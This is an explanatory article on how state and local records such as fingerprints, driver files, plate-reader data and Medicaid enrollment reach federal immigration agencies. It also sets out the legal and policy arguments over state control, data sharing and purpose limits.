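# Shared Government Data Systems, AI, and State and Local Control over Records

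## How state and local records reach federal agencies

State and local governments in the United States keep most of the everyday records about their residents. Police departments and county jails take fingerprints when they book someone. State motor vehicle departments (DMVs) hold names, home addresses, birth dates, photographs and vehicle registrations. Police run license plate readers, as do many shopping malls and neighborhood associations. These cameras record the plate, time, place and often the appearance of every passing vehicle. Benefit agencies keep files on people who apply for health coverage or food aid, and those files can include immigration status.

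Federal agencies gather much less of this information themselves. The FBI runs the national fingerprint and criminal history files, but local police supply most of the records in them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) keeps the immigration records, and two of its agencies appear throughout the disputes over state data. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) includes the Border Patrol, whose agents also make arrests far from any border. ICE has a deportation branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations, and a criminal investigations branch, Homeland Security Investigations. Being in the country without legal status is by itself a civil violation, while crossing the border unlawfully is a crime, and much state law on cooperation with federal agencies depends on that difference.

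Interoperability is the ability of separately run systems to exchange records automatically, without a person approving each exchange. Data fusion means linking records from separate databases so that someone can search or analyze them as one file on a person, vehicle or place. A firewall, in this field, is any legal rule or technical design meant to keep records gathered by one government, or for one purpose, from reaching another government or being used for another purpose. Purpose limitation is a legal firewall that bars an agency from using data it collected for one purpose for another purpose without new legal authority.

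### Five routes

The simplest way for a federal officer to get a state record is to ask a state employee for it, and a state can stop this kind of sharing by instructing its employees not to do it. According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Roadside Assist* (2026), ICE and CBP officers used to email Washington State's Department of Licensing for copies of license applications and photographs, and employees emailed them back. The practice came to light in 2018, and the department stopped it except where a judge had issued a warrant. In Oregon, the legislature restricted such help in 2017. ICE's direct requests to the state DMV for drivers' addresses fell from 40 in 2016 to three in 2018 and none in 2019, according to *ICE leverages people's trust in state DMVs to target deportations*, part of the American Dragnet report by Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology.

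Five other routes are harder to close. Elena, a hypothetical resident of a mid-sized city in Washington State, illustrates how they work. She came to the country on a visa that has since expired, and she owns a car.

**Automatic forwarding.** City police arrest Elena for shoplifting, and the county jail sends her fingerprints to the FBI to check for a criminal record or outstanding warrants. The FBI automatically passes the prints to DHS under Secure Communities, a program that began in 2008. DHS already has her prints from her visa application, so it finds a match, and ICE learns where she is being held. ICE can then send the jail a detainer, a request to hold her for up to 48 hours past her normal release time so that ICE can take custody. ICE's *Secure Communities*, an archived explanation for the public, states that state and local police cannot have prints checked for criminal history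 alone.

**Self-service query.** Some months after the prosecutor drops the charge, a Border Patrol agent notices Elena's car in traffic and enters the plate number. The query travels through Nlets, a nonprofit network that police agencies use to search one another's records, including state driver and vehicle files. Nlets stores no driver files of its own. It checks a nine-character code that identifies the agent's agency, then passes the query to the Washington State Patrol's switch, which fetches the registration from the Department of Licensing and returns it. In 2020 Nlets gave its response time as 1.79 seconds. The agent then checks the name of the registered owner, who may not be the driver, against DHS databases. *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline* (Marcos, 2026) draws on agents' court testimony to describe how officers go to a place they consider "target rich," run plates, and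 can move from first glance to arrest within minutes.

Each state decides in advance which agencies may query its data through Nlets and which kinds of search it will answer, according to a letter to governors from Senator Wyden and other members of Congress (Office of Senator Wyden, 2025). Computers then handle the queries, which numbered over 290 million for driver and vehicle data in the year to October 2025. Queries from ICE do not include a reason for the search, so even an attentive state official could not tell whether one was for a smuggling case or a civil arrest.

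In a **side-door search**, an agency with access to a database searches it for an agency without access. On the same drive, Elena passes a plate reader that belongs to her city's police. The department does not share its data with immigration agencies, but it has opened its cameras to police departments elsewhere through a network run by Flock Safety, a private company. An ICE officer with no login asks a detective in another state to look up her plate. The detective runs the search under the detective's own account and tells the officer where and when the car appeared. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) contrasts this with "front door" access, where a department deliberately shares its cameras with the Border Patrol, and "back door" access, where the Border Patrol searches a department's cameras without its explicit authorization. Both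 of those are self-service queries of a different database. Side-door searches came to light in 2025 only because some officers had typed words such as "ICE", rather than something general like "investigation", into the field where Flock requires a reason.

In a bulk transfer, an agency responds to a request by handing over all or much of a database, rather than answers about named people. For example, Elena goes to a hospital with appendicitis, and a caseworker signs her up for Medicaid, the health coverage program for people with low incomes that states run and the federal government oversees and helps fund. (Its emergency coverage is open to people without legal status who otherwise qualify.) The state reports enrollment data to the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). In 2025 CMS agreed to share such data with ICE, and more than 20 states sued. NHPR's *ICE shared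 Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge let CMS share certain details about immigrants without lawful status, including home addresses. ICE does not have to ask about Elena by name to receive such details.

In the Medicaid case, the states had already given their data to one federal agency, which then gave it to another. Federal agencies can also demand data directly from states. Pinder (2026) reported in *A tussle over driver's license data that could affect NY, NJ commutes* that the Trump administration wanted the personal details of 17 million commercial drivers and threatened to end federal funding for the nationwide database that holds them. That database is a pointer system, a central index that shows which state holds a person's record. The states keep the full records, but the index still includes names, birth dates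 and Social Security numbers.

**Purchase from a data broker.** Elena's license record is also for sale. The Georgetown report *American Dragnet* found that Washington's Department of Licensing earned more than $26 million in 2017 by selling driver and vehicle records to brokers, including LexisNexis. Brokers combine such records with other data and sell access to government agencies. Congress passed the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 to stop stalkers, but the law expressly lets states share records with government agencies and with brokers who supply those agencies. Between March 2021 and the report's publication, ICE paid a LexisNexis subsidiary $3.9 million for license information and other records. ICE concedes that broker records are often incomplete, wrong or out of date. Even so, an agency can buy a driver's license number from a broker and use it to request records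 through Nlets, since every state answers Nlets queries that use a license number.

| Route | Who decides that the record moves | Does an official of the state or city that collected it see the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic forwarding | The FBI and DHS, under federal policy | No. The jail sends the prints for a criminal check |
| Self-service query | The federal agent, within limits the state set in advance | No. Computers answer |
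| Side-door search | An officer elsewhere who has access and agrees to search | Usually not, though an audit log may show the search later |
| Bulk transfer on demand | State leaders, sometimes under threat of losing money, or a federal agency that already holds a copy | Yes, if the demand goes to the state. No, if a federal agency passes on its own copy |
| Purchase from a data broker | The broker and the agency that buys | No. The state sees only its own sale to the broker |

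AI does several jobs along these routes. Flock's software turns images from license plate cameras into text, so an officer can search for a plate number or for a gray pickup with a roof rack and a broken window. ICE's phone app Mobile Fortify sends a photograph of a face, a contactless fingerprint or a picture of an identity document to CBP, whose matching systems return possible identities, according to the *Mobile Fortify* entry in DHS's public inventory of AI uses. The government databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). To link records and rank leads, ICE has ELITE, a tool from the data analytics company Palantir. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* presents a manual for software that fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each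 and attaches a "confidence score" to the person's address, drawing partly on Department of Health and Human Services data. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* entry describes a narrower use of AI, in which language models only extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants, and officers review the resulting leads. If that is right, much of the linking and scoring may be ordinary database work.

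### Why a state or city might refuse

One reason is that some local officials object to spending local money and staff time on immigration enforcement, which is a federal job. The Congressional Research Service's *“Sanctuary” Jurisdictions* (2020) describes this view alongside others in the debate. The county pays for the time a deputy spends on a civil immigration case.

Another reason to limit sharing is trust. The American Immigration Council's *Sanctuary Policies* (2025) presents sanctuary policies as a way to build cooperation between local police and communities with many immigrants. The reasoning is that immigrants will not report or testify about a burglary if they expect to be deported as a result. Driver's license programs also depend on trust. Washington began issuing licenses without regard to citizenship in 1993, and 18 other states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico have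 since done the same, largely on the argument that roads are safer when drivers have been tested and identified. The safety benefit they expect depends on people being willing to apply and give their address. Whether limits on sharing make people safer is a contested empirical question.

Some states also disagree with current federal policy. Washington's leaders have said since 2017 that the state will not help target or apprehend people for civil immigration violations, and the state made that position law in 2019. Federal officials answer that the records save time and prevent mistakes. In 2020 the acting DHS secretary, Chad Wolf, wrote that ICE officers had long used DMV records to confirm a target's identity, address and vehicle, and had also used them to find witnesses and victims.

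### What a sanctuary policy does and does not forbid

A sanctuary policy is a state or local government's rule limiting the help that its employees, jails or data systems give to federal civil immigration enforcement. Federal statute does not define the term, and some places given the label reject it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Sanctuary” Jurisdictions* (2025). The Justice Department nonetheless published a list in August 2025 naming 13 states, 18 cities and four counties.

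State and local policies on immigration enforcement vary. Some bar police from arresting anyone solely for a civil immigration violation, or from asking about immigration status outside a criminal investigation. Others stop jails from honoring detainers, which jails may lawfully decline, or keep officials from telling ICE when a prisoner will be released. By contrast, some state and local agencies sign 287(g) agreements, under which their officers exercise some federal immigration powers.

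Sanctuary policies do not make anyone's presence lawful or prevent federal agents from operating locally. If Elena's jail ignores the detainer and releases her on time, ICE officers can arrest her on the sidewalk. Most of these policies let police help with federal criminal cases, and a jail in a sanctuary state still sends fingerprints to the FBI.

A Washington statute bars state agencies from using "funds, facilities, property, equipment, or personnel" to help enforce federal laws or programs that target residents solely on the basis of immigration status, among other grounds, subject to exceptions. Because the list includes equipment, the rule arguably covers a state computer that answers a federal query automatically, and the University of Washington researchers contend that the state has been breaking the law this way. Many other policies are narrower, restricting only what employees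 do or covering the DMV but not the state police who run the Nlets connection.

### Four legal terms

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt a state law expressly. Courts can also find that Congress did so implicitly, because federal rules cover the whole field or because the state law obstructs them. Federal power over immigration is very broad, so federal lawyers argue preemption first when they challenge a sanctuary policy.

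By contrast, the anti-commandeering rule, drawn from the Tenth Amendment, bars Congress from ordering states or their officers to carry out a federal program. The federal government can send its own agents to find Elena, but it cannot order the county sheriff to do it. In practice, the hard cases fall between the two doctrines, where a state calls its policy a refusal to help and the federal government calls it obstruction.

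Congress can get around the rule, within limits, by attaching conditions to grants that states are free to turn down. The conditions must be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the spending. They must not put so much pressure on states that they have no real choice, or induce them to do something unconstitutional. In April 2025 the Department of Transportation wrote to all recipients of its funds that failure to cooperate with ICE could cost them the money. Cities and states that sue over such threats argue, among other things, that Congress never authorized the condition and that highways have little to do with deportation.

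Section 1373 (8 U.S.C. 1373), a federal statute, prohibits states and localities from banning the sharing of citizenship or immigration status information with federal immigration authorities, but it does not require anyone to share. A Washington deputy who chose to tell ICE about Elena's expired visa could invoke it against a county ban. Courts disagree about whether the statute violates the anti-commandeering rule, and they also have to settle how much it covers. *Is Federal Anti-Sanctuary Law Constitutional?* (Fishman, 2025) is a defense of the statute written for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration. Fishman argues that the statute's whole point is to let local officers tell ICE when a prisoner is due for release. Sanctuary jurisdictions read "immigration status" to mean only legal status, which would exclude release dates and home addresses. On that reading,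 the statute barely applies to Elena's driver file, because Washington's Department of Licensing says its driver and plate database contains no information about anyone's immigration status.

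## Three views on who should control shared records

Most people who argue over records like Elena's hold a version of one of three views, or a mix of them. Federal officials and many police groups think any agency with a lawful use for a record should be able to get it, whichever government collected it. Many state attorneys general, some members of Congress and researchers at the University of Washington want the government that collected a record to decide who else may use it. Civil liberties groups and privacy scholars care less about which government holds a record, and object when any government merges records and uses them for a new purpose. State lawyers often argue for both state control and privacy in the same lawsuit.

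### The case for letting records flow

Supporters of sharing argue first that the Constitution leaves immigration to the federal government. The Justice Department made this argument when it sued New York in 2025 over the Green Light Law. That 2019 law lets people get a standard driver's license without proving lawful presence, and it forbids the DMV to give records to ICE or CBP without a court order or a judge's warrant. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the department wrote that immigration raises concerns that "belong to the Nation as a whole, not a single state" and argued that Congress had left no room for a patchwork of state rules about how its immigration laws work.

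Although New York won the case, the lawyers also had a good answer to the narrow reading of Section 1373, under which "immigration status" means only legal status. Federal agencies already know people's legal status better than any state does, so on that reading Congress protected federal access to information those agencies mostly have. The lawyers argued that the statute must therefore cover information a DMV has and ICE may lack, such as a home address. They said an address bears on status because noncitizens must report a move within ten days and can face deportation if they don't.

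The anti-commandeering rule is the obvious obstacle to this view. Supporters of sharing answer that asking a state for a record burdens it much less than giving orders to its officers. A county needs a bed and a deputy to hold Elena past her release time, while a state computer can answer a query about her car in less than two seconds. ICE made the same argument around 2012, when it told local police that Secure Communities added no "new or additional requirements" because they would keep taking fingerprints as before.

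The Justice Department found some support for this in *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made local police run background checks on gun buyers. The justices contrasted such orders with laws that only require states to provide information, but they did not decide whether Congress may impose that requirement.

#### The lesson of 2001

Police officials often cite the attacks of September 11, 2001, as well. In 2026 New York barred its local police from working for ICE in civil immigration cases. Michael Filicetti, the sheriff of Niagara County on the Canadian border, promised to obey the law but objected to it. Police1's *N.Y. sheriffs protest as state law limiting ICE cooperation goes into effect* quotes him calling communication between local, state and federal police one of the most important lessons of the attacks.

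The national commission that investigated the September 11 attacks reported in 2004 that agencies had treated information as their own property, and it urged them to accept a duty to share it. Two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had traveled together. By March 2000 the CIA knew that Hazmi, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not get the two men onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001. In April 2001, before Hazmi was on the list, an Oklahoma trooper stopped him for speeding, ran a check, found nothing and wrote a ticket.

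This example supports only part of the case for opening state files to ICE. One federal agency failed to share information with another, and the federal government failed to share it with a trooper. ICE's requests for driver records instead ask states to share information with the federal government. A better example is the last week of August 2001, when the FBI was looking for both men and each had a California driver's license in his own name. Quick access to state files might have helped the FBI find them. But most sanctuary policies would let the FBI have those files today, since they exempt criminal cases.

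Police groups answer that nobody can reliably sort cases this way in advance. ICE's criminal investigators work on smuggling and trafficking, and a driver record can help them before anyone knows what kind of case it is. ICE's *NY law enforcement agencies address dangers of New York's Green Light Law* describes a news conference at which 17 agencies and groups, including the state's sheriffs' and police chiefs' associations, asked New York to reconsider. Matthew Albence, then ICE's acting director, said ICE wanted the access that every other police agency in the state had, not a list of people without legal status.

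Patrick Phelan, president of the state chiefs' association, wrote to DHS in 2020 that sharing "across local, state and federal boundaries" was critical to safety, according to The Washington Times (2020). The state's sheriffs made a similar case against new limits in April 2026, according to *NY sheriffs push back on Hochul immigration proposals* (2026). Eric Butler, the sheriff of Cattaraugus County, argued that if ICE cannot collect people inside a secure jail, it will arrest them in neighborhoods, where officers and bystanders face more danger.

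#### The executive order on information silos

Supporters of sharing also argue that because the federal government pays for much of what states do, it may inspect the records of how the money is spent. On March 20, 2025, President Trump made this idea a general instruction in the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025). According to its title, the order aims to stop waste, fraud and abuse by "eliminating information silos", meaning databases that other agencies cannot readily search.

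The order has four main parts:

- Agency heads must give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, and allow agencies to share and consolidate them, in order to find waste, fraud and abuse.
- Within 30 days, agency heads must withdraw or change any guidance that stands in the way of such sharing.
- The secretary of labor must receive all unemployment data and the related payment records.
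- Agency heads must ensure "unfettered access to comprehensive data from all State programs that receive Federal funding", even when a third party stores the data.

Trump limited all of this to what existing law allows, so the order gave federal agencies no new legal power over the states and told them to use whatever power they already had. The part about federal records ties access to the search for waste and fraud, but the later part about state programs gives no purpose.

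The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) supports the order with figures reported by agencies, which estimated improper payments at $236 billion in fiscal year 2023, 74% of it overpayments, and $2.7 trillion over 20 years. Much of that money was not stolen, since improper payments include honest mistakes and poor recordkeeping. Joined data can still catch some of these errors. For example, an agency that keeps paying a dead person can learn of the death from another agency's records.

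In Medicaid, the fraud argument is directly linked to immigration. Federal Medicaid money covers little beyond emergency care for people without legal status, so CMS has a reason to check status. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, defended its sharing with DHS in July 2025 as "focused on identifying waste, fraud, and systemic abuse". But Axios' *HHS shares Medicaid enrollees' data for immigration enforcement* (2025) also noted an Associated Press report that the agreement let ICE use people's identities and locations to deport them. Checking whether the state billed correctly for treating Elena's appendix would not require ICE to know where she lives. Supporters of sharing therefore have to defend ICE's use of the data on the basis of federal power over immigration.

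They also make an identity argument about truck drivers. When 22 states sued in August 2026 to keep the federal government from taking the national index of commercial drivers, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote that the department needed the files to check who was driving semis, "information that we are ENTITLED to get". *DOT Says It's Entitled to CDL Information as 22 States Sue* (Bishop, 2026) reported that federal officials cited Operation Highway Shield, which they credited with taking more than 800 dangerous truck drivers off the roads. More than 50 of those drivers, around 6 percent, were in the country illegally, so these results better support checking truck drivers in general than checking their immigration status. DHS, however, told Pinder that it was targeting dangerous "illegal aliens" who did not know traffic laws or English.

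### The case for state and local control

Supporters of state control argue that the anti-commandeering rule means little if federal agencies can keep using a state's computer systems after its officials have refused to help. Jay Inslee, then governor of Washington, used the rule's language in 2018 when he told reporters that the state would not let the federal government "commandeer the use of our state resources". On this view, a computer that state taxpayers bought is as much a state resource as a deputy's working time.

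In November 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and 39 other members of Congress wrote to governors that their states were giving ICE "frictionless, self-service access" to residents' data (Senator Wyden's office, 2025). About 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States and Canada have had such access for more than 20 years. The members urged governors to block ICE and other DHS agencies from the automatic system, and to consider blocking other federal agencies whose agents now work on immigration. A blocked agency could still request a record, but a state employee would read the request first. ICE and its criminal investigators made just under 900,000 driver and vehicle queries in the year to October 2025, about 0.3 percent of the total. Blocking them would leave almost all ordinary data sharing between police departments in place.

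Supporters of sharing can fairly reply that nobody is forcing the states to share their records. Each state chooses its own Nlets settings, and any governor can have them changed. This weakens the comparison with commandeering, because the federal government has not taken over a system that the state can switch off.

#### Nobody to hold to account

Supporters of state control have a better argument about how states came to consent. Wyden and the other signers found that few state officials understood the system, and that governors, attorneys general and legislators had not been fully briefed on how much their states were sharing. Voters cannot judge a decision if the people they elected do not know that anyone made it. The anti-commandeering rule rests partly on the same concern, since the Supreme Court has reasoned that when Congress gives orders to state officials, voters lose track of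 which government to blame.

Washington State's history shows a difference between sharing by people and sharing by machines. When people emailed driver records, the public could see who had done it. After the Seattle Times exposed the practice in 2018, the licensing department's deputy director resigned and the governor publicly apologized. The director later left, citing personal reasons.

The automatic searches led to confusion instead. In July 2025 the Seattle television station King 5 reported that ICE was using the licensing department's own search system to make immigration arrests. Officials denied it, but a day later they reversed themselves and accused ICE of lying about how it used the system. When the University of Washington Center for Human Rights asked about searches through Nlets, the licensing department and the State Patrol gave it very different numbers.

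The researchers published a licensing department count of 2,671,776 federal queries between January and November 2025. Many were lawful and routine, such as document checks at the Canadian border. Neither agency could readily have told a voter how many were for immigration arrests, because the queries did not include a reason.

Publicity eventually worked. Governor Bob Ferguson's office moved to block ICE's deportation branch from the state's driver records when the congressional letters were about to appear. Voters can therefore hold officials accountable for an automatic system if someone finds out how it works and tells them. For that reason, the University of Washington researchers want more than a block, and have asked the state to give independent researchers six years of logs showing every search.

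#### Data given on a promise

The other main argument for state control is that sharing records can break promises made to the people in them. From 2017 onward, immigrants in Washington applied for driver's licenses after the state had said it would not help find them for civil violations. Marcos concludes that automatic sharing with DHS "betrays the promises" made in such states.

The federal government has broken a promise of its own and explained why it believes it is allowed to. Its health insurance website used to tell immigrant families that the government would not use their status information for immigration enforcement. Another page said that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) would use personal information only to run its programs. In November 2025, the CMS *Notice of Medicaid Information Sharing* announced that the agency would give such information to ICE. CMS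 conceded that states, doctors and patients might have relied on the old statements, but decided that this reliance deserved "little to no weight".

CMS gave two main reasons. First, a 1952 statute requires federal agencies to make available to immigration authorities any information in their records about the identity and location of noncitizens. Second, the old assurances depended on a 2013 ICE policy of not using health coverage data as the basis for civil cases, which ICE was free to drop and did drop in October 2025. CMS also quoted a 2018 brief in which California's lawyers, trying to show how narrow Section 1373 was by comparison, described the 1952 statute as reaching "broad swaths of information".

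This is a respectable legal argument. The judge who let CMS share basic details in December 2025 called that sharing "clearly authorized by law" but kept medical records off limits, according to The Washington Times (2025). The argument is weaker as an answer to the people concerned. A patient with appendicitis who read the website, which the government wrote to persuade such patients to enroll, would not have known about a statute from 1952.

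The argument also has an important limit for states, because the 1952 statute covers only records in federal hands. It covers the copy of Elena's Medicaid file that the state sent to CMS, but not her driver file while that file stays with the state. CMS's own policy reflects this limit, since it requires states to send data only on people in federally funded Medicaid. CMS told states that had also sent data on people in purely state-funded programs that they had done so voluntarily, and that separating the two groups was up to them.

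#### Records that states built to share with one another

The attorneys general who sued over the truck drivers' index make a version of this argument on behalf of states. Their predecessors joined a system in which each state could check whether another had suspended a driver. New York alone queries it about 30,000 times a day, according to Pinder. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), the nonprofit that operates the index, told the states it would hand over the data after it faced losing more than $10 million in federal funding.

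Kwame Raoul, the attorney general of Illinois, argued that this put "the whole system in jeopardy". States may stop contributing to a shared index if any of its funders can take a full copy. The states also argued that the personal data belongs to them, and that checking a driver's identity, medical fitness and immigration status is their job. Raoul announced in *Attorney General Raoul Secures Preliminary Injunction Blocking Trump Administration's Unlawful Demand* (2026) that a federal judge had blocked the demand while the case continues.

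State control protects officials who want to help ICE as well as those who don't, which is awkward for the people who favor it. ICE has signed cooperation agreements covering more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). A Florida trooper told the newspaper that he runs side-door searches in Flock for ICE officers who can show a warrant for the driver's arrest or deportation. Florida has decided to help, and a supporter of local control has no obvious reason to object. But if Elena's city has opened its cameras to Florida police, Florida's decision can override her city's.

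To prevent this, a state has to control how others use its records after it shares them. New York tried to do so with the Green Light Law, which makes anyone who receives DMV records certify that they will not use them for civil immigration purposes or pass them to ICE or CBP, with narrow exceptions. Recipients must also keep a record of their uses for five years, and a violation is a felony. The Justice Department's lawyers objected that the state was regulating federal officers. However the courts rule on that objection, the more effectively a state controls its shared records, the more it appears to be trying to govern the people and agencies that receive them.

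### The case against merging records for new purposes

Supporters of purpose limits think both sides are asking the wrong question. They care whether a government uses a record for the reason it was collected, and don't much mind which government uses it.

Privacy scholars have described the harm in two ways that apply to Elena. One of the privacy problems that law professor Daniel Solove distinguished in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) is aggregation, in which facts that reveal little separately reveal a lot together. A hospital has Elena's address, a camera recorded when her car passed an intersection on Tuesday, a jail has her fingerprints, and DHS has a record of her expired visa. By combining these records, an officer can learn who she is, that she may be deportable, and where to wait for her.

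Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that people's expectations about how their information will be shared depend on the setting in which they gave it. Patients expect a hospital to pass their address to a billing office, and the billing office to pass it to an insurer, but they do not expect it to reach the police. On this account, a transfer can be wrong even when none of the information is secret and every agency involved is entitled to hold it.

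Angelina Godoy, who directs the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, has made a similar point about license plate readers. In NWPB's *data sharing with federal immigration agencies might violate Washington law*, Godoy accepts that police could have legitimate uses for the data but worries that anyone who combines plate sightings with other data can track a person's movements over time.

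In 1973 an advisory committee to the federal health department recommended that people be able to stop information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Congress wrote a version of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, but with large gaps. The act binds federal agencies, so it doesn't cover most of what a state does with its own files. It also lets federal agencies give records to one another for authorized law enforcement if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing. And it protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, as the CMS notice points out, so it doesn't protect Elena.

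Supporters of purpose limits see Executive Order 14243 as the opposite of this principle, since "silo" is an unflattering name for a database that serves one purpose. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticized the order for going against good data security practice and serving deportation goals at the expense of privacy. Separate databases limit the damage that a breach or a dishonest employee can do, and consolidation removes that protection.

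The order also shows how quickly the purpose of sharing records can change. Trump justified it entirely by waste, fraud and abuse, and its text does not contain the word "immigration". Eight months later, in its notice about Medicaid, CMS listed the order among four that set out the immigration priorities CMS meant to advance by giving information to ICE. For people who worry about merging records, this is a textbook case of officials opening files to catch fraud and then needing only another notice to use them for something else.

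Supporters of sharing have a strong reply, which is that purpose limits are laws, and legislatures can change them or write exceptions. Congress did so in 1952, when it told federal agencies to give immigration authorities what they knew about noncitizens' whereabouts. Critics of the Medicaid transfer therefore cannot rest their whole case on broken rules. They also have to argue that the rule Congress wrote is too broad now that an agency can match millions of addresses at once. That argument is reasonable, but it is one for Congress, and a court may not be able to act on it.

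A strict rule against new uses would also block some that few people would want to forbid, such as matching unemployment claims against death records. Most supporters of purpose limits would instead have a legislature approve each new use openly, with limits on what agencies may copy and how long they may keep it, so that no official can approve a new use by changing a setting or a web page.

### State fusion centers and other tests

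Supporters of state control and supporters of purpose limits can usually agree on a response when the federal government requests records, but they disagree when a state merges records itself.

Fusion centers are the clearest case. In these offices, usually run by state or local police, officers from different agencies pool information and analyze it together. States and large cities set up most of them after the September 11 attacks, in response to agencies' failure to share information beforehand, and there are now about 80. DHS gives them grants and has posted its own intelligence officers in many of them. They first focused on terrorism, but many soon took on crime in general.

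A fusion center meets the standard of state control because a governor or legislature chose to have one, a state agency runs it, and voters can demand its closure. If DHS officers in the building can see records that the state has decided to keep from ICE, the state should fix that leak.

Supporters of purpose limits object to the fusion center itself. Michael German and Jay Stanley warned in the American Civil Liberties Union's *What's Wrong With Fusion Centers?* (2007) that agencies from several governments could work under whichever government's rules allowed the most collection and the least oversight, which they called "policy shopping". A state's strict privacy law may therefore not protect its residents inside its own fusion center. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, both law professors, argued in *Network Accountability for the Domestic Intelligence Apparatus* (2011) that oversight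 bodies usually watch one agency each and nobody watches what the agencies do together. They proposed tamper-proof logs of searches and a way for people to correct errors in their own records.

Some evidence supports this worry. In 2012 investigators for a United States Senate subcommittee examined 610 draft intelligence reports that DHS officers at fusion centers had filed over 13 months. DHS had declined to publish 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect civil liberties. DHS called the investigation out of date and misleading. In 2021 Maine's House of Representatives voted to close the state's fusion center after a state trooper alleged in a lawsuit that it had illegally collected and kept information on people, but the state Senate voted to keep it open.

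In 2026, California lawmakers voted to share driver's license information with a national database run by a nonprofit, over the objections of privacy advocates. DHS then subpoenaed the nonprofit for the records of 17 million truck drivers (Fry and Johnson, 2026, *As CA debated sharing driver data, DHS subpoenaed trucker records*). Elected legislators had made the California decision in public, as supporters of state control ask. But privacy advocates were worried about pooling the records at all, and the subpoena seems to support that concern. Once many states have put their records in one place, a federal agency can seek them all with one subpoena. States can challenge it in court, but by then they have already chosen to share a copy of their records.

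The same disagreement appears in smaller matters. Washington's licensing department sold driver records to data brokers while the state was telling immigrants that it would protect them. A supporter of state control could consider the sale a bad decision but still believe the state had the right to make it. A supporter of purpose limits would say that no agency should sell addresses that people had to provide in order to drive.

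Purpose limits sometimes favor the federal government. Suppose the Transportation Department wanted the truck drivers' files only to check that states were issuing licenses properly. That is close to why states built the index, and a supporter of purpose limits might allow it, with rules on Social Security numbers and a ban on passing the data on. A supporter of state control could still object that the records belong to the states. In the actual lawsuit, the states claimed the data as their own and also alleged that the department meant to pass it to DHS for immigration enforcement. The second argument is probably more persuasive to anyone who does not already care about federalism.

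### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, which evidence cannot settle. A person who thinks immigration law should apply equally everywhere will not give up that view because a state computer system is involved. But much of the disagreement depends on four questions that have at least partial answers.

1. Can a refusal work technically? Supporters of state control need it to. A September 2026 fact sheet from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (2026) counted 213 immigration arrests since August 2025 that followed federal searches of Washington plates, some of them after the state had begun restricting access. Zawodny (2026), in *Maryland blocked sharing driver data sharing with ICE*, reported that ICE was still using Maryland driver data to make traffic stops and arrests despite a new state law. If records keep arriving by some other route, the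 better advice may come from people who tell states to collect and pool less in the first place.

2. Do courts protect a refusal? Federal judges have sided with New York on its driver records and, for now, with the states on the truck drivers' index. One has also let CMS pass on addresses that states had already sent it. A state's legal position seems to depend heavily on whether it still holds the only copy, and if that is right, officials should think hard before they send a copy anywhere.

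3. How much of the change is due to AI? Police were running plates through Nlets long before anyone worried about language models. If simple lookups lead to most arrests, a state can do a lot by changing who has access. If the larger change comes from software that links scattered records and ranks the people in them, access rules for each database will miss it, and limits on combining records become more important.

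4. Do limits on sharing make people less safe? Sheriffs and police chiefs expect that they do, because investigators lose leads. State officials expect the opposite, because frightened victims and witnesses stay away from the police. A clear answer would move people who have no fixed view on immigration. It would matter less to supporters of purpose limits, who accept that privacy rules sometimes make an investigator's job harder.

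## Can a state keep fingerprints from immigration authorities?

No state has managed it so far. A state can keep an arrested person's fingerprints from ICE only by keeping them from the FBI too, and its own police need the results of the FBI's check. The governors of Illinois, New York and Massachusetts faced this problem in 2011 when they tried to leave Secure Communities, the program through which the FBI passes prints to DHS. States have had more success refusing to hold people in jail for ICE, and most of the debate since then has been about jails.

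ICE started Secure Communities in October 2008 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Congress had given ICE $200 million in December 2007 to find people in prisons and jails whose crimes made them deportable. Before the program, ICE could screen inmates in only 14 percent of local jails, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Operations of United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Secure Communities* (2012).

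### From the booking desk to the detainer

In an internal memo of October 2010, lawyers at ICE described the path that the prints take. Elena's arrest for shoplifting would go like this:

1. The jail sends her prints and personal details to the state identification bureau, the office that keeps the state's criminal records. The bureau forwards them to the FBI.
2. The FBI searches its own criminal files. Its computers also route the prints to the DHS fingerprint database, which by 2011 held information on more than 91 million people, including travelers and applicants for immigration benefits.
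3. DHS finds the prints from Elena's visa application, and the FBI's system sends an immigration query to an ICE support center in Vermont.
4. Staff at the center look her up in as many as 16 databases and make a first judgment about whether the government can deport her.
5. The center alerts the local ICE office. It also sends its answer back through the FBI and the state bureau to the jail, if the state has the equipment to receive it.

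An officer in the local ICE office then checks Elena's history again and decides whether to send the jail a detainer.

The state bureau handles the prints before the FBI copies them to DHS, and its only choice is whether to send them to the FBI. ICE's lawyers acknowledged that states send prints voluntarily. States do so because the FBI tells them in return about arrests in other states. If the FBI stopped sharing that information, Elena's jail would not find out that another inmate was wanted for murder in Ohio.

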